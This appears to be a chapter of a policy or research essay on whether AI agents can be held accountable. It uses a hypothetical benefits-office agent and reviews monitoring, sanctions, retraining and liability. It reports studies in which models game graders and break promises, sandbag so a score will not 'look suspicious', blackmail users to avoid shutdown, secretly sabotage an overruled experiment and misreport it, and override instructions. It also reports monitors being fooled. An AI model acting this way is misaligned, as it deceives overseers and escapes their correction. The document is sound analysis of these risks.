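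One of AISI's tests measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes at most. Telling four-weekly pay from monthly pay takes a person far less than 40 minutes, so a model like this could probably do it without any notes. If it did, the benefits office's log would show a payslip followed by a payment, with no explanation. But a model that can work without notes may still write them most of the time.

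A missing explanation matters less when a reviewer can check the result directly. An auditor who has the payslips can recalculate a tenant's benefit even if the agent didn't explain its figure. But suppose the agent must choose which of two qualifying families gets the last emergency flat. There may be no correct answer to compare its choice with, so the auditor would mainly want to know whether it chose for a good reason, and the family that lost would want to know too.

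### AI reviewers

The natural reply to worries about detection is that software can record everything an AI agent does and another AI system can read the whole record. With an AI reviewer, the benefits office could check every decision on the day the agent makes it, instead of checking a sample each quarter.

This is a strong objection to step 3 of the argument under test, which is that AI agents make harm harder to notice in time. In Anthropic's cases, the evidence existed from the day of each incident, but no reviewer was looking for it. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which would take a person about 85 working years at one minute each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000. People would then have had to read about 920 transcripts to find the seven that mattered, which a small team could do.

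Frequent automated review can also find faults before they cause harm. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. The monitors found that models had exploited various faults in the test set-ups, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Cost may keep some companies from searching their records for harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that reads fewer of its records will therefore have fewer incidents to report. A benefits office would have far fewer records to search, since 10,000 decisions a day is fewer than four million a year.

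The harder problem is that AI reviewers miss some harmful acts, and the share they miss depends heavily on the test. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI monitor AISI examined missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of harmful acts in standard tests but up to 23% in harder ones. The agent in the benefits office makes 50 errors a day, so over 60 days a reviewer would miss about 15 of them at a 0.5% miss rate and about 690 at 23%. These figures are only a rough guide, because AISI was testing for sabotage and the benefits agent's errors are unintentional.

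Reviewers also raise false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions will produce about 100 false alarms a day, compared with at most 50 real ones. After a few weeks in which two out of three alerts are false, staff may give them as little attention as Knight's staff gave the 97 emails. The 12 hours in the earlier example must also include the time someone needs to investigate an alert and stop the agent.

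Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action and so act as limits before the fact, caught this behaviour reliably. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one. They would have missed it because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were a simulation and concluded that it was doing no real harm.

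Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way round this. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without anything that had come before. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the systems were real. The model seems to have judged the evidence better when it had not first read a long argument for ignoring it. This result comes from one transcript, but it is a reason to have an AI reviewer judge an agent's actions before reading the agent's explanation.

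A reviewer can also share the agent's blind spots even if it never reads the agent's reasoning. In the earlier example, the agent had a 10% chance of misunderstanding four-weekly pay. If the reviewer has an independent 10% chance, there is only a 1% chance that both misunderstand it. But if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, working from the same instructions, the chance that both are wrong stays close to 10%. If both are wrong, the reviewer will approve all 500 bad decisions every day. The office could guard against this by using a different model as the reviewer, or by having a person who understands four-weekly pay work out a few dozen of those claims from the payslips each week.

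## Do sanctions and future prospects move an AI agent?

When an auditor finds a wrong refusal, the benefits office can repay the tenant. The finding prevents the next wrong refusal only if it changes how somebody behaves. A human caseworker may be careful before any audit because she knows that an auditor's report could lead to sanctions or hurt her prospects. Step 4 of the argument under test is that an AI agent has a weaker reason to be careful, or none.

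### Why sanctions work on people

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which depends on the chance of conviction and the severity of the sentence. Suppose a caseworker could earn £200 by approving a friend's false claim. If auditors catch one such claim in ten and the fine is £1,000, her expected loss is £100, so she will approve the claim if she cares only about money. Doubling either the fine or the rate of detection would remove her profit. The condition *pS* ≥ *b*² in the earlier model expresses the same comparison. Since auditors cost the office more than fines do, this reasoning favours rare checks with heavy penalties. But Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity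 of the punishment.

An official may also work hard because she wants a better job later. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) models such career concerns. A manager's results depend on her ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the results. Good results raise their estimate of her ability, so they offer her higher pay. They expect her to work hard to impress them and allow for it, so her effort doesn't mislead them, but if she slacked she would look less able than she is. The incentive fades as employers learn how able she is. If their estimate already rests on nine equally informative results, the tenth gets only a tenth of the weight.

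An AI agent would almost immediately reach the point where new results add little information about its ability. If the benefits office scored all 10,000 decisions that its agent makes in a day, the next decision would have a weight of about one in 10,000 in the office's estimate of that ability. Even an agent that wanted a good reputation would have little reason to take care over any single case, at least until an update changed its ability and made new results informative again.

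Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguished between voting to sanction, which removes any politician whose record falls below some standard, and voting to select, which picks whichever candidate seems likely to govern better. If all candidates were alike, voters would lose nothing by removing a politician who missed the standard. When candidates differ, voters who look ahead will keep that politician if the challenger seems worse. The benefits office would face the same problem if it promised to dismiss anyone who got more than 3% of claims wrong, then found that a caseworker at 4% was better than every applicant. If it kept her, her colleagues would learn that it doesn't always carry out the threat.

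Becker's model of deterrence assumes an offender who foresees punishment and wants to avoid it, and Holmström's model assumes a manager who expects to be rewarded later. Selection does not require an agent to foresee or care about punishment or reward.

### The case that AI agents have nothing to fear

Kolt's article on governing AI agents argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent may fail when the agent is an AI. Incentives such as profit shares and penalties work by appealing to self-interest. Kolt quotes Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (2019), which points out that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. Lemley and Casey argue that a legal penalty can deter a robot only if somebody has built its cost into the algorithm. Telling the benefits agent that it will lose £10,000 for a wrong refusal would achieve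 nothing unless its training had made that loss matter to it.

Enforcement has the same weakness. A principal can end the relationship, seek a legal penalty or damage the agent's reputation, but Kolt doubts that AI agents value money, freedom or reputation by default. Ending the relationship may also hurt the principal more than the agent if important work depends on the agent, and some agents might resist being shut down. Monitoring doesn't solve this, because it finds problems but doesn't penalise or prevent them.

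Kolt also cites the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, who compare the duties the law imposes on trustees and other agents to the criminal law against bank robbery. Both replace supervision with deterrence. The law punishes robbers so that banks needn't search every customer at the door. If nothing could deter robbers, banks would have to search everyone.

Kolt also argues that sanctions often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motive, but an AI customer service agent that gives a false answer in an unfamiliar situation more often lacks competence. Punishing people for incompetence works no better. Doubling the fine won't teach a caseworker how four-weekly pay works, though she may start refusing every claim that looks unusual.

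The argument about competence seems right for many everyday errors, but the argument about motives is less certain. Kolt says only that self-interest is "arguably absent" and mentions limited but growing evidence of it. Lemley and Casey's phrase about programming also fits older software better than today's language models. Engineers train these models rather than writing aims into their code, so experiments are needed to find out whether training has produced anything that works like a motive.

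### Promises and threats in a prompt

The simplest experiment is to offer a model money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under each version of the instructions. Some versions promised pay for every correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, some did both, and some did neither. None of these variations made a significant difference.

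The models had room to improve on several tasks. With neutral instructions, their average accuracy was 25% on sudoku and 27% on counting zeros. But Belotti and colleagues set models with adjustable reasoning to a high level from the start and capped the length of every answer, so the prospect of earning more could not make a model reason for much longer.

In one test, Mistral 7B, a small model, showed some sign of responding to financial incentives. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's stated motivation before a task rose from 81.0 to 85.0 when the prompt offered money, and to 89.2 when it threatened a loss of money. The offer slightly lowered its performance score, from 5.11 to 5.01. The threat made its answers about 4% longer without reliably changing the score. Emotional appeals have had little more effect. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*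 (2026), human-written encouragement raised accuracy by 2.2%, and angry messages lowered it by 0.1%.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences that models state and the incentives that affect their work. So even if money is the wrong reward, an outcome that a model says it values may not motivate it either. In the experiment, a model enters a contest to translate a passage or write a report on a technical failure. The researchers tell the model that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if expert judges prefer its entry. They then compare the model's work for outcomes it says it values with its work for outcomes it says it doesn't.

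Models respond to incentives when a game states the payoffs explicitly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some models chose contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. Longer deliberation moved their choices closer to what economic theory predicts. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tests career concerns in a two-round game. An AI agent learns whether its task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and tells a user how confident it is. It earns 0.10 in each round if the user delegates to it, so it might gain by overstating its confidence or by protecting its credibility for the second round. Because the prompt tells the agent to maximise that payoff, the test can show whether a model knows how to protect its future prospects, but not whether it would try to without that instruction.

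The null results also have a weakness, because a model has little reason to believe that money promised in a prompt is real, or that it could ever spend it. For the same reason, a caseworker would not work harder if a stranger phoned and offered her £50 a claim.

### What models learn about their grader

A better experiment would change what a model believes about consequences without stating them in a prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In this training, an automatic grader scored the model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour became more likely.

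The main test of honesty worked as follows:

1. The researchers generated a large set of documents describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
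3. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and do a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Saved early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Saved late in training | 87% | 9% |

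When the late copy believed the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, but it almost never did so when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late copy described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report.

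Later copies may simply be more suggestible. To test this, the researchers also instilled beliefs about harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against each other. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other authorities. So training seems to have made the model attend to its grader in particular.

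Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect. Another group had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks in which it learned to edit the tests meant to check its work. On one style choice, swapping the beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

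These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the evidence about honesty comes from a single training run without safety training. A released model might behave differently. Still, the results contradict the broad version of step 4. The model's behavior differed by 78 points depending on which of two beliefs it held about a grader. That is a very large response to expected consequences, and few laws influence people as much.

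It is less clear whether an employer can use that response. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model at work as a kind of grader, but the benefits office's auditor doesn't score the model during training. Her audits will deter the model if it treats her like its old grader, but may not if it infers that her reports never reach the company that trains it.

A model that optimizes for a good score may also give the reviewer what she wants to see. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Secretary of Transportation who requires useless cameras panders in much the same way. An auditor who wrongly marks four-weekly payments as errors could teach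 such an agent to refuse them.

### Habits, expectations and interests

"Reward" can mean what shaped a model in the past or what it pursues now. Suppose the benefits agent was trained on scores that favoured speed, and so learned to read only the first payslip in each file. It may keep doing this when nobody rewards speed any more, without considering any score. A threat will not change this habit, but new training or a plain instruction to read every payslip might.

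An agent that expects a consequence can change its conduct within a single task, as the late copy of o3 did. It doesn't need to remember earlier tasks or plan for later ones. The office can influence the agent by changing what it believes about the audit, but only for as long as the agent holds that belief.

A caseworker who wants promotion also has an interest that persists from one file to the next, so she will work harder today for a better post next year. Højmark and colleagues make a similar distinction among models that seek reward. Some may treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, while others may want it in order to get something later, such as influence or avoiding retraining. Their experiment can't show which kind a model is, because both kinds do what they think the grader wants.

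*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an agent's interest in its future for AI assistants that work for the same person over a long period. The agent's payoff includes a bonus, the cost of its effort and a term δ*V*, where *V* is the value of its future position and δ is the weight it gives to that future. The paper treats δ as a feature of the agent's behavior, not a feeling. A company could raise δ by letting the agent keep its memory, giving it a longer tenure or describing its role differently.

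In the same model, a bonus for success may fail. If nobody verifies the outcome, an agent offered any such bonus will always report success. If the office verifies one claim in ten, extra effort can change the agent's pay only in those cases, so the bonus gives one tenth of the incentive that full verification would. In the other nine tenths, the agent earns the bonus by reporting success, whatever the result.

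Tests involving shutdown come closest to the threat of dismissal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that test. The scenarios were artificial, but they show that the prospect of shutdown can change what a model does.

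The threat made the model behave worse. An agent facing punishment can either behave well or try to prevent the punishment, as officials do when they shred files. The model's blackmail does not prove that it has a lasting interest in its own survival, because an agent that wants only to finish today's task also has a reason to stay switched on until the task is done.

### Good conduct that depends on being watched

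If an agent behaves well because it expects review, it may behave worse where it expects none. Suppose the benefits agent skips a required check in 1% of the files it thinks an auditor will read and in 10% of the others. The auditors read only grants above £500, which make up a tenth of the files, and the agent has worked this out. They will report that it skips the check 1% of the time, but the true figure is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%. A manager who relied on the audit would probably give the agent more discretion, mostly over files that nobody reads.

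An AI agent, like a human caseworker, can take care only with the files it expects an auditor to read. The remedy for both is to choose files at random after the work is finished, so that nothing in a file shows whether it will be audited. This gives review after the fact an advantage over testing beforehand, because a model may recognise a test. But random selection doesn't help with work that leaves no trace. If the auditor can see that the agent opened a payslip but not whether it considered what the payslip meant, the agent can open every payslip and ignore the contents.

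Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that adapted to the people watching it. In a simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected on ethical grounds to an experiment on a model. The project leader overruled it and restricted its right to post in the team's discussion. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it. So it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let it run, and reported that it had completed successfully. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left anything out.

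Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, secretly in 11 of them. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for situations likely to produce such behaviour and had adjusted this one while testing Gemini, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work or about which model is safest. But the case shows that review can lead a model to hide misconduct without preventing it. It also suggests that an auditor should ask specific questions, because Gemini was able to leave out the one fact that mattered when asked for a summary.

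Other evidence suggests that some models don't adapt in this way. *Trilemma* (2026) describes simulated workplaces in which AI agents acting for different employees have to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. Suspecting a test did not change whether or how the agents of two of the employees deceived others. Gemini also sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to rule out an effect, but the results don't fit an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched.

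### Retraining and withdrawal

Like a sanction, retraining an AI model follows a bad act and changes future conduct, but it works even if the model can't be frightened. It can also reach further. Disciplining one caseworker improves the others only if they hear about it and worry, whereas releasing a retrained model can change every copy in use at once. Withdrawing a model can also affect every copy, and it works even when nobody knows why the model went wrong.

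This works through selection and correction rather than deterrence. It suits failures of competence particularly well, since a model that misreads four-weekly pay can learn to read it correctly.

Retraining changes every copy of the model, which is also its main danger. If new training fixes how the model handles four-weekly pay but makes it too generous to tenants with two jobs, every copy will overpay them from the next morning. The office's old audit results will be a poor guide to the new version. Selection depends on past files predicting future ones, and each update makes them less reliable predictors.

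Retraining failures can be harder to notice when the model is tracking its grader. Suppose the auditors catch the benefits agent inventing reasons for refusals, and the developer trains it on those cases until it stops. The agent may have learned not to invent reasons, or it may have learned only that graders check the reasons given for refusals, and still invent reasons for the size of a grant. Højmark and colleagues warn of this and cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. An honest model and one that seeks reward can give identical answers in training, so scoring those answers can't favor the honest one.

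An agent that valued its present aims would have another reason to hide mistakes, because discovery would lead to retraining, which could change those aims. For such an agent, retraining would be a sanction in the full sense and would have the drawbacks of other sanctions.

The office also may not be able to do any of this itself. Most principals rent a model from a developer and can only change its instructions and permissions or stop using it. The threat to stop is weak when nobody else can do the work, so an office that wants to be able to stop has to keep a second model ready, or enough trained people to cover the urgent cases.

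### Tests that look like real work

Suppose the office suspects that its agent is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with the office's, and that it behaves well only until it gets the job. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who can test such an agent before deploying it but cannot punish it or restrict what it does afterwards. If the agent recognises the tests, they are useless, because it will pass them and then do as it likes.

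The tests become useful if the agent can't tell them from real work and can't remember how many it has taken. A developer can arrange this by resetting the model after each task or by running several copies side by side.

In the benefits office, let the good action be an honest payment and the bad action a diversion of the money. A misaligned agent gains *R* from a diversion in real work and loses 1 from a real honest payment. It gets nothing if the office doesn't deploy it. The office runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it pays honestly in all of them. Since every task looks the same to the agent, it has to choose one probability *γ* of paying honestly and use it throughout. Its expected payoff is

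*γ*ᴺ[(1 − *γ*)*R* − *γ*].

The term *γ*ᴺ is its chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what it can expect from the one real task. If it always pays honestly, it gets the job but ends up worse off than without it. If it never does, it doesn't get the job. Its best choice lies between the two, at

*γ* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)].

The table applies this formula to an agent with *R* = 9, which wants a diversion nine times as much as it dislikes an honest payment.

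| Number of tests | Chance that it pays honestly in each task | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 20 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

More tests make the agent behave better in each task, which Chen and colleagues call the disciplining effect, but also make it more likely to give itself away at least once, which they call the screening effect. Even an agent that gets through 20 tests undetected will pay honestly 86% of the time in the real task, because it can't tell that task from a test.

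Under the model's assumptions, an honest agent never makes a mistake. If an honest agent instead gets 0.5% of cases wrong, its chance of being rejected under a rule that requires a perfect score is about 10% after 20 tests and 22% after 50. The office could allow an occasional failure, since the misaligned agent in the table would fail more than a tenth of its tests, but the office would then have to recalculate how that agent would respond to the softer rule.

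The office might sometimes want to deploy an agent it knows is misaligned. Suppose an honest payment is worth as much to the office as a diversion costs it. If the office commits itself to a long series of tests and a pass mark just below 90%, the agent with *R* = 9 will pay honestly about 90% of the time, and the office gains on balance. This works only if the office sticks to the pass mark. An agent that pays honestly 80% of the time is still worth having, so if the office could change its mind, it would deploy that agent too, and the agent would have no reason to do better. Without commitment, Chen and colleagues find, the office can do no better than if it could identify misaligned agents and turn them all away, though that is still much better than having no tests.

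Randomising the number of tests can replace the agent's loss of memory, but only if the office commits to a rule in advance. Otherwise an agent that remembers everything will know when it has reached the last possible round and will divert the money then.

All of this depends on tests that look real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also points out that an AI able to tell a simulation from the real world may hide its intentions until it is deployed. Chen and colleagues show that the method can tolerate some clues, as long as none of them ever proves to the agent that its work is real. The office could meet that condition more easily than most, by copying old claims and changing the names. But an agent that can look up each claimant in the tax records will soon find out which claimants exist, and therefore which claims are real. Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test in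 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. This shows that it was suspicious, as the method requires, but not that it was certain which tasks were real.

The tests discipline an agent only if it wants a diversion enough to risk having to make a real honest payment. If it places little value on a diversion, it will usually fail the tests by not paying honestly, which suits the office. An agent that treats a suspected test as harmless play might behave worse because it is unsure whether it is being tested. Anthropic first gave a similar explanation for its security incidents but later withdrew it.

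### Giving AI agents something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a more radical idea, which would supply what Lemley and Casey found missing. They would give AI systems with their own goals the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. Their main concern is conflict between people and powerful AI systems. An AI has little to lose by resisting people who may switch it off or retrain it at will, but being able to own things and trade would give it a reason to avoid conflict. A court could also penalize an AI by taking away its property.

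Kolt reports the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem the law of agency tries to solve. Kolt adds that an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Such a conflict could easily arise in the benefits office. Suppose the agent owns an account and loses £50 for each mistake that is discovered. Auditors find half of its overpayments, but only one in twenty underpayments is discovered, because few tenants know what they should have received. An overpayment then costs the agent £25 on average, and an underpayment £2.50. When a claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid, the agent will refuse it to protect its account. An agent without an account would have no reason to favour either decision.

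The objection is strongest against giving self-interest to an AI that has none. Salib and Goldstein start from a system that already has its own goals, so the conflict of interest exists before anyone gives it property. Whether today's agents have such goals is an empirical question. The tests with promises of money suggest that current models would not value an account for its own sake, so at present the proposal would bring the benefits office a risk of conflict of interest with little prospect of deterrence.

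### Officials who have little to fear

One reply to step 4 is that it exaggerates how much sanctions matter for people. Many governments make it hard to dismiss civil servants, and few civil servants lose their jobs for poor work. A good caseworker reads the second payslip because careful caseworkers do that, and she would read it even on the day before her retirement. If people are careful mainly because of professional norms, an AI agent with good norms might not need to fear sanctions either.

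Rare dismissals are weak evidence that sanctions have little influence on officials. As Weingast and Moran argued about Congress, a threat that everyone takes seriously seldom has to be carried out. Officials also care about promotion, interesting work and their colleagues' opinions, all of which they can lose while keeping their jobs. Feinstein found that congressional hearings made agencies less likely to repeat a fault, which suggests that outside pressure influences officials in addition to whatever norms they have.

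But the reply has some merit, because developers try to train norms into their models. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include behaving consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it. In the sabotage scenario, ten of the twelve models never secretly interfered in their combined 200 runs. Something other than fear of a penalty may explain this, since the scenario included no threat of one.

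Many of the same models did interfere openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team about it. An official with strong principles may likewise refuse to carry out a policy that she thinks is wrong. Norms therefore reduce some kinds of drift but produce others. A principal who relies on them has to accept that the agent may put its principles before her instructions, though she has a chance to reverse the disobedience when it is open.

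It is harder to know which norms an agent has. The office's 500 caseworkers learned their norms from different families, schools and employers, so one bad norm is unlikely to affect them all, and a colleague who doesn't share it may speak up. Copies of one model have the same norms, good or bad. A clean audit record can't show which, because an agent with good norms will produce one and so will an agent that acts only to get a good score. The office would learn more from files in which the agent had a reason to cut corners and no reason to expect anyone to look.

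## Can the people and firms behind the agent be sanctioned instead?

An AI agent has no money to lose, but the companies that build, sell and use it do. If a court makes the vendor of the benefits agent compensate every tenant whom the agent wrongly refuses, the vendor has a motive to prevent wrongful refusals, which the agent may lack, and it can change the agent's instructions, permissions and training. Fines for delivery vans work the same way, by deterring the drivers and owners. On this view, step 4 of the argument under test may be true but doesn't matter much.

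The US government leans towards this view. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability laws work better than new rules. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators want to add to those laws by imposing civil and criminal liability on both makers and users of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

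### How liability turns into limits

Suppose the benefits agent wrongly refuses 50 claims a day and each mistake costs the vendor £2,000 in compensation, or £100,000 a day. The vendor could have a person approve every refusal. If the agent refuses 2,000 claims a day and each approval costs £10, that comes to £20,000 a day. If the approvers catch 40 of the 50 mistakes, the vendor avoids £80,000 a day in compensation, so it will hire them.

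The state lets the vendor run its agent as it likes and holds the vendor to account in court only after a harm. The vendor expects this and gives the agent less discretion, so the agent can no longer refuse a claim on its own. Lawyers already advise companies along these lines. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, recommends that companies document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

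Even if liability succeeded completely, it would therefore show that accountability after the fact can control companies, not that an AI agent can safely have wide discretion. Companies may respond to liability by limiting their agents' discretion in advance. Those limits may well be better than statutory ones, since a vendor can relax them as soon as its agent improves.

But a vendor will mainly restrict the actions it has to pay for. If tenants sue over refusals and the office never claims for overpayments, the vendor will require approval only for refusals. It might even adjust the agent to approve doubtful claims, which would reduce its legal bill and increase the office's losses.

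### Four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Under liability, a court makes the injurer pay after the harm. Under regulation, an authority sets safety requirements beforehand. He identified four considerations that bear on the choice:

1. whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk
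2. whether the injurer could pay for all the harm
3. whether the injurer would face a lawsuit
4. what each system costs to run.

Liability looks better than regulation when companies know their own risks best, and it is often cheaper because courts get involved only if harm occurs. But if injurers can't pay or expect to escape a lawsuit, regulation looks better.

#### Who knows the risk

A vendor usually knows more about its agent than a regulator does, which favours holding the vendor liable over having the regulator set a cap. The vendor has the test results and the records of past mistakes, and it can find out whether its customers need a cap of £500 or £800. A regulator who set one cap for every benefits office would get it wrong for most of them.

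However, companies often don't know their own risks. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its security incidents, and it began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one. An authority that collected reports from both companies might have seen the connection sooner than either did.

Knight Capital is a harder case for supporters of liability. Liability works by making a company bear the losses it causes others, but Knight's $460 million loss was its own, so it already had nearly the strongest financial incentive possible to prevent it. Even so, the firm had never connected its $2 million limit to anything that could stop an order. Most brokers did not make the same mistake, so the incentive may still work in general, but a rule requiring a working limit would have addressed Knight's fault directly.

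#### Whether the firm can pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Consider a firm worth $1 billion whose agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm:

- The expected harm is $100 billion / 1,000 = $100 million.
- The firm can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay $1 billion / 1,000 = $1 million.

The firm therefore bears 1% of the cost it imposes on others. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the firm only $500,000, so a firm that cares only about money won't buy it.

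Liability gives a judgment-proof firm less reason to make a disaster smaller than to make it rarer. Suppose restricting what the firm's agent can reach would cut the worst case from $100 billion to $20 billion. This would prevent $80 million of expected harm, but the firm would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. Permissions and spending caps mostly work by limiting the size of the damage, so the firm has the least reason to adopt some of the limits that would help most.

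A legislature can't make up for a low chance of being caught by raising the fine, which is the remedy Becker's reasoning would suggest. If a court catches one offence in a hundred and each does $50 million of harm, the fine has to be $5 billion for the expected fine to equal the harm, and a firm worth $1 billion can't pay that.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion and could easily pay for most of the harm described so far. Inability to pay is a more serious problem for the many small companies that build agents on other companies' models, and for any company whose agent could cause a catastrophe. A law could require them to buy insurance. At a fair price, full cover for the firm in the example would cost $100 million, so the firm would pay for the whole expected harm, and the insurer would probably insist on safeguards before selling the policy. But an insurer with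 $10 billion could not cover a $100 billion loss. The threat of prison might still deter a manager whose company could never pay, provided a prosecutor could prove what the manager knew.

#### Whether anyone sues

Harms that are small for each person can escape liability too. Suppose the benefits agent underpays 10,000 tenants by £30 a week for 13 weeks. Each loses £390, and together they lose £3.9 million, which the vendor could afford. If one tenant in twenty discovers the mistake and one in five of those brings a claim, the vendor faces 100 claims and pays £39,000. That is 1% of the harm, the same share as for the firm that risked $100 billion.

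Some victims never learn that anything happened. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither had noticed. Liability can do little in such cases unless the company reports itself, and a company that expects to pay for the incidents it reports has a reason not to look hard for them.

A public body or a representative of all the tenants could sue for the whole £3.9 million. That would restore most of the vendor's incentive, but someone would still have to discover the underpayments first.

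#### What the system costs

Relying on courts saves money when accidents are rare, because nobody has to pay inspectors to visit the many companies that do no harm. This advantage disappears when accidents are common and small. A lawyer would charge more than £390 to recover £390, and in a dispute over an AI agent both sides may also have to hire experts to examine the model. But once a programmer has written a spending cap into an agent's software, applying it to another payment costs almost nothing.

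By these four considerations, liability suits medium-sized harms whose victims notice them and can tell who is responsible. A botched delivery or a wiped home computer would often qualify. Liability is much weaker against catastrophes, which firms can't pay for, and against small losses spread over thousands of people.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Regulation alone fails because the regulator doesn't know each party's risk, and liability alone fails because some parties can't pay damages and others avoid being sued. A minimum standard binds even firms that couldn't pay damages, while liability gives firms with unusual risks a reason to do more than the minimum.

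### Several firms behind one agent

Shavell's comparison assumes that a court can tell who caused the harm. Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this is often difficult with AI agents. American agency law, which governs people who act for others, treats each relationship as one between a single principal and a single agent. But an AI agent's behaviour depends on at least four parties. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds the software that turns it into an agent, and the user tells it what to do. Most users have no contract with most of these companies and can't see the instructions or filters the companies have added.

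In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS could each probably have prevented the loss. The car rental firms dealt only with PocketOS, and the other three companies could each have told them that someone else was to blame.

Cheong and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely settle such disputes. Without internal logs, the same harmful act could result from careless testing, a risk someone knowingly took, or a restriction someone added to prevent worse harm.

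Sharing the blame also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a safeguard would cost £30,000 and prevent £100,000 of harm. If four companies each expect to pay a quarter of the damages, each would save only £25,000 by adding the safeguard, so none will add it alone. They might agree to split the cost, but only if they know about one another and can bargain. A court could instead make every participant liable for the full amount. Cheong and colleagues warn that this could penalise companies with little control over the outcome, such as one that supplied some of the training data.

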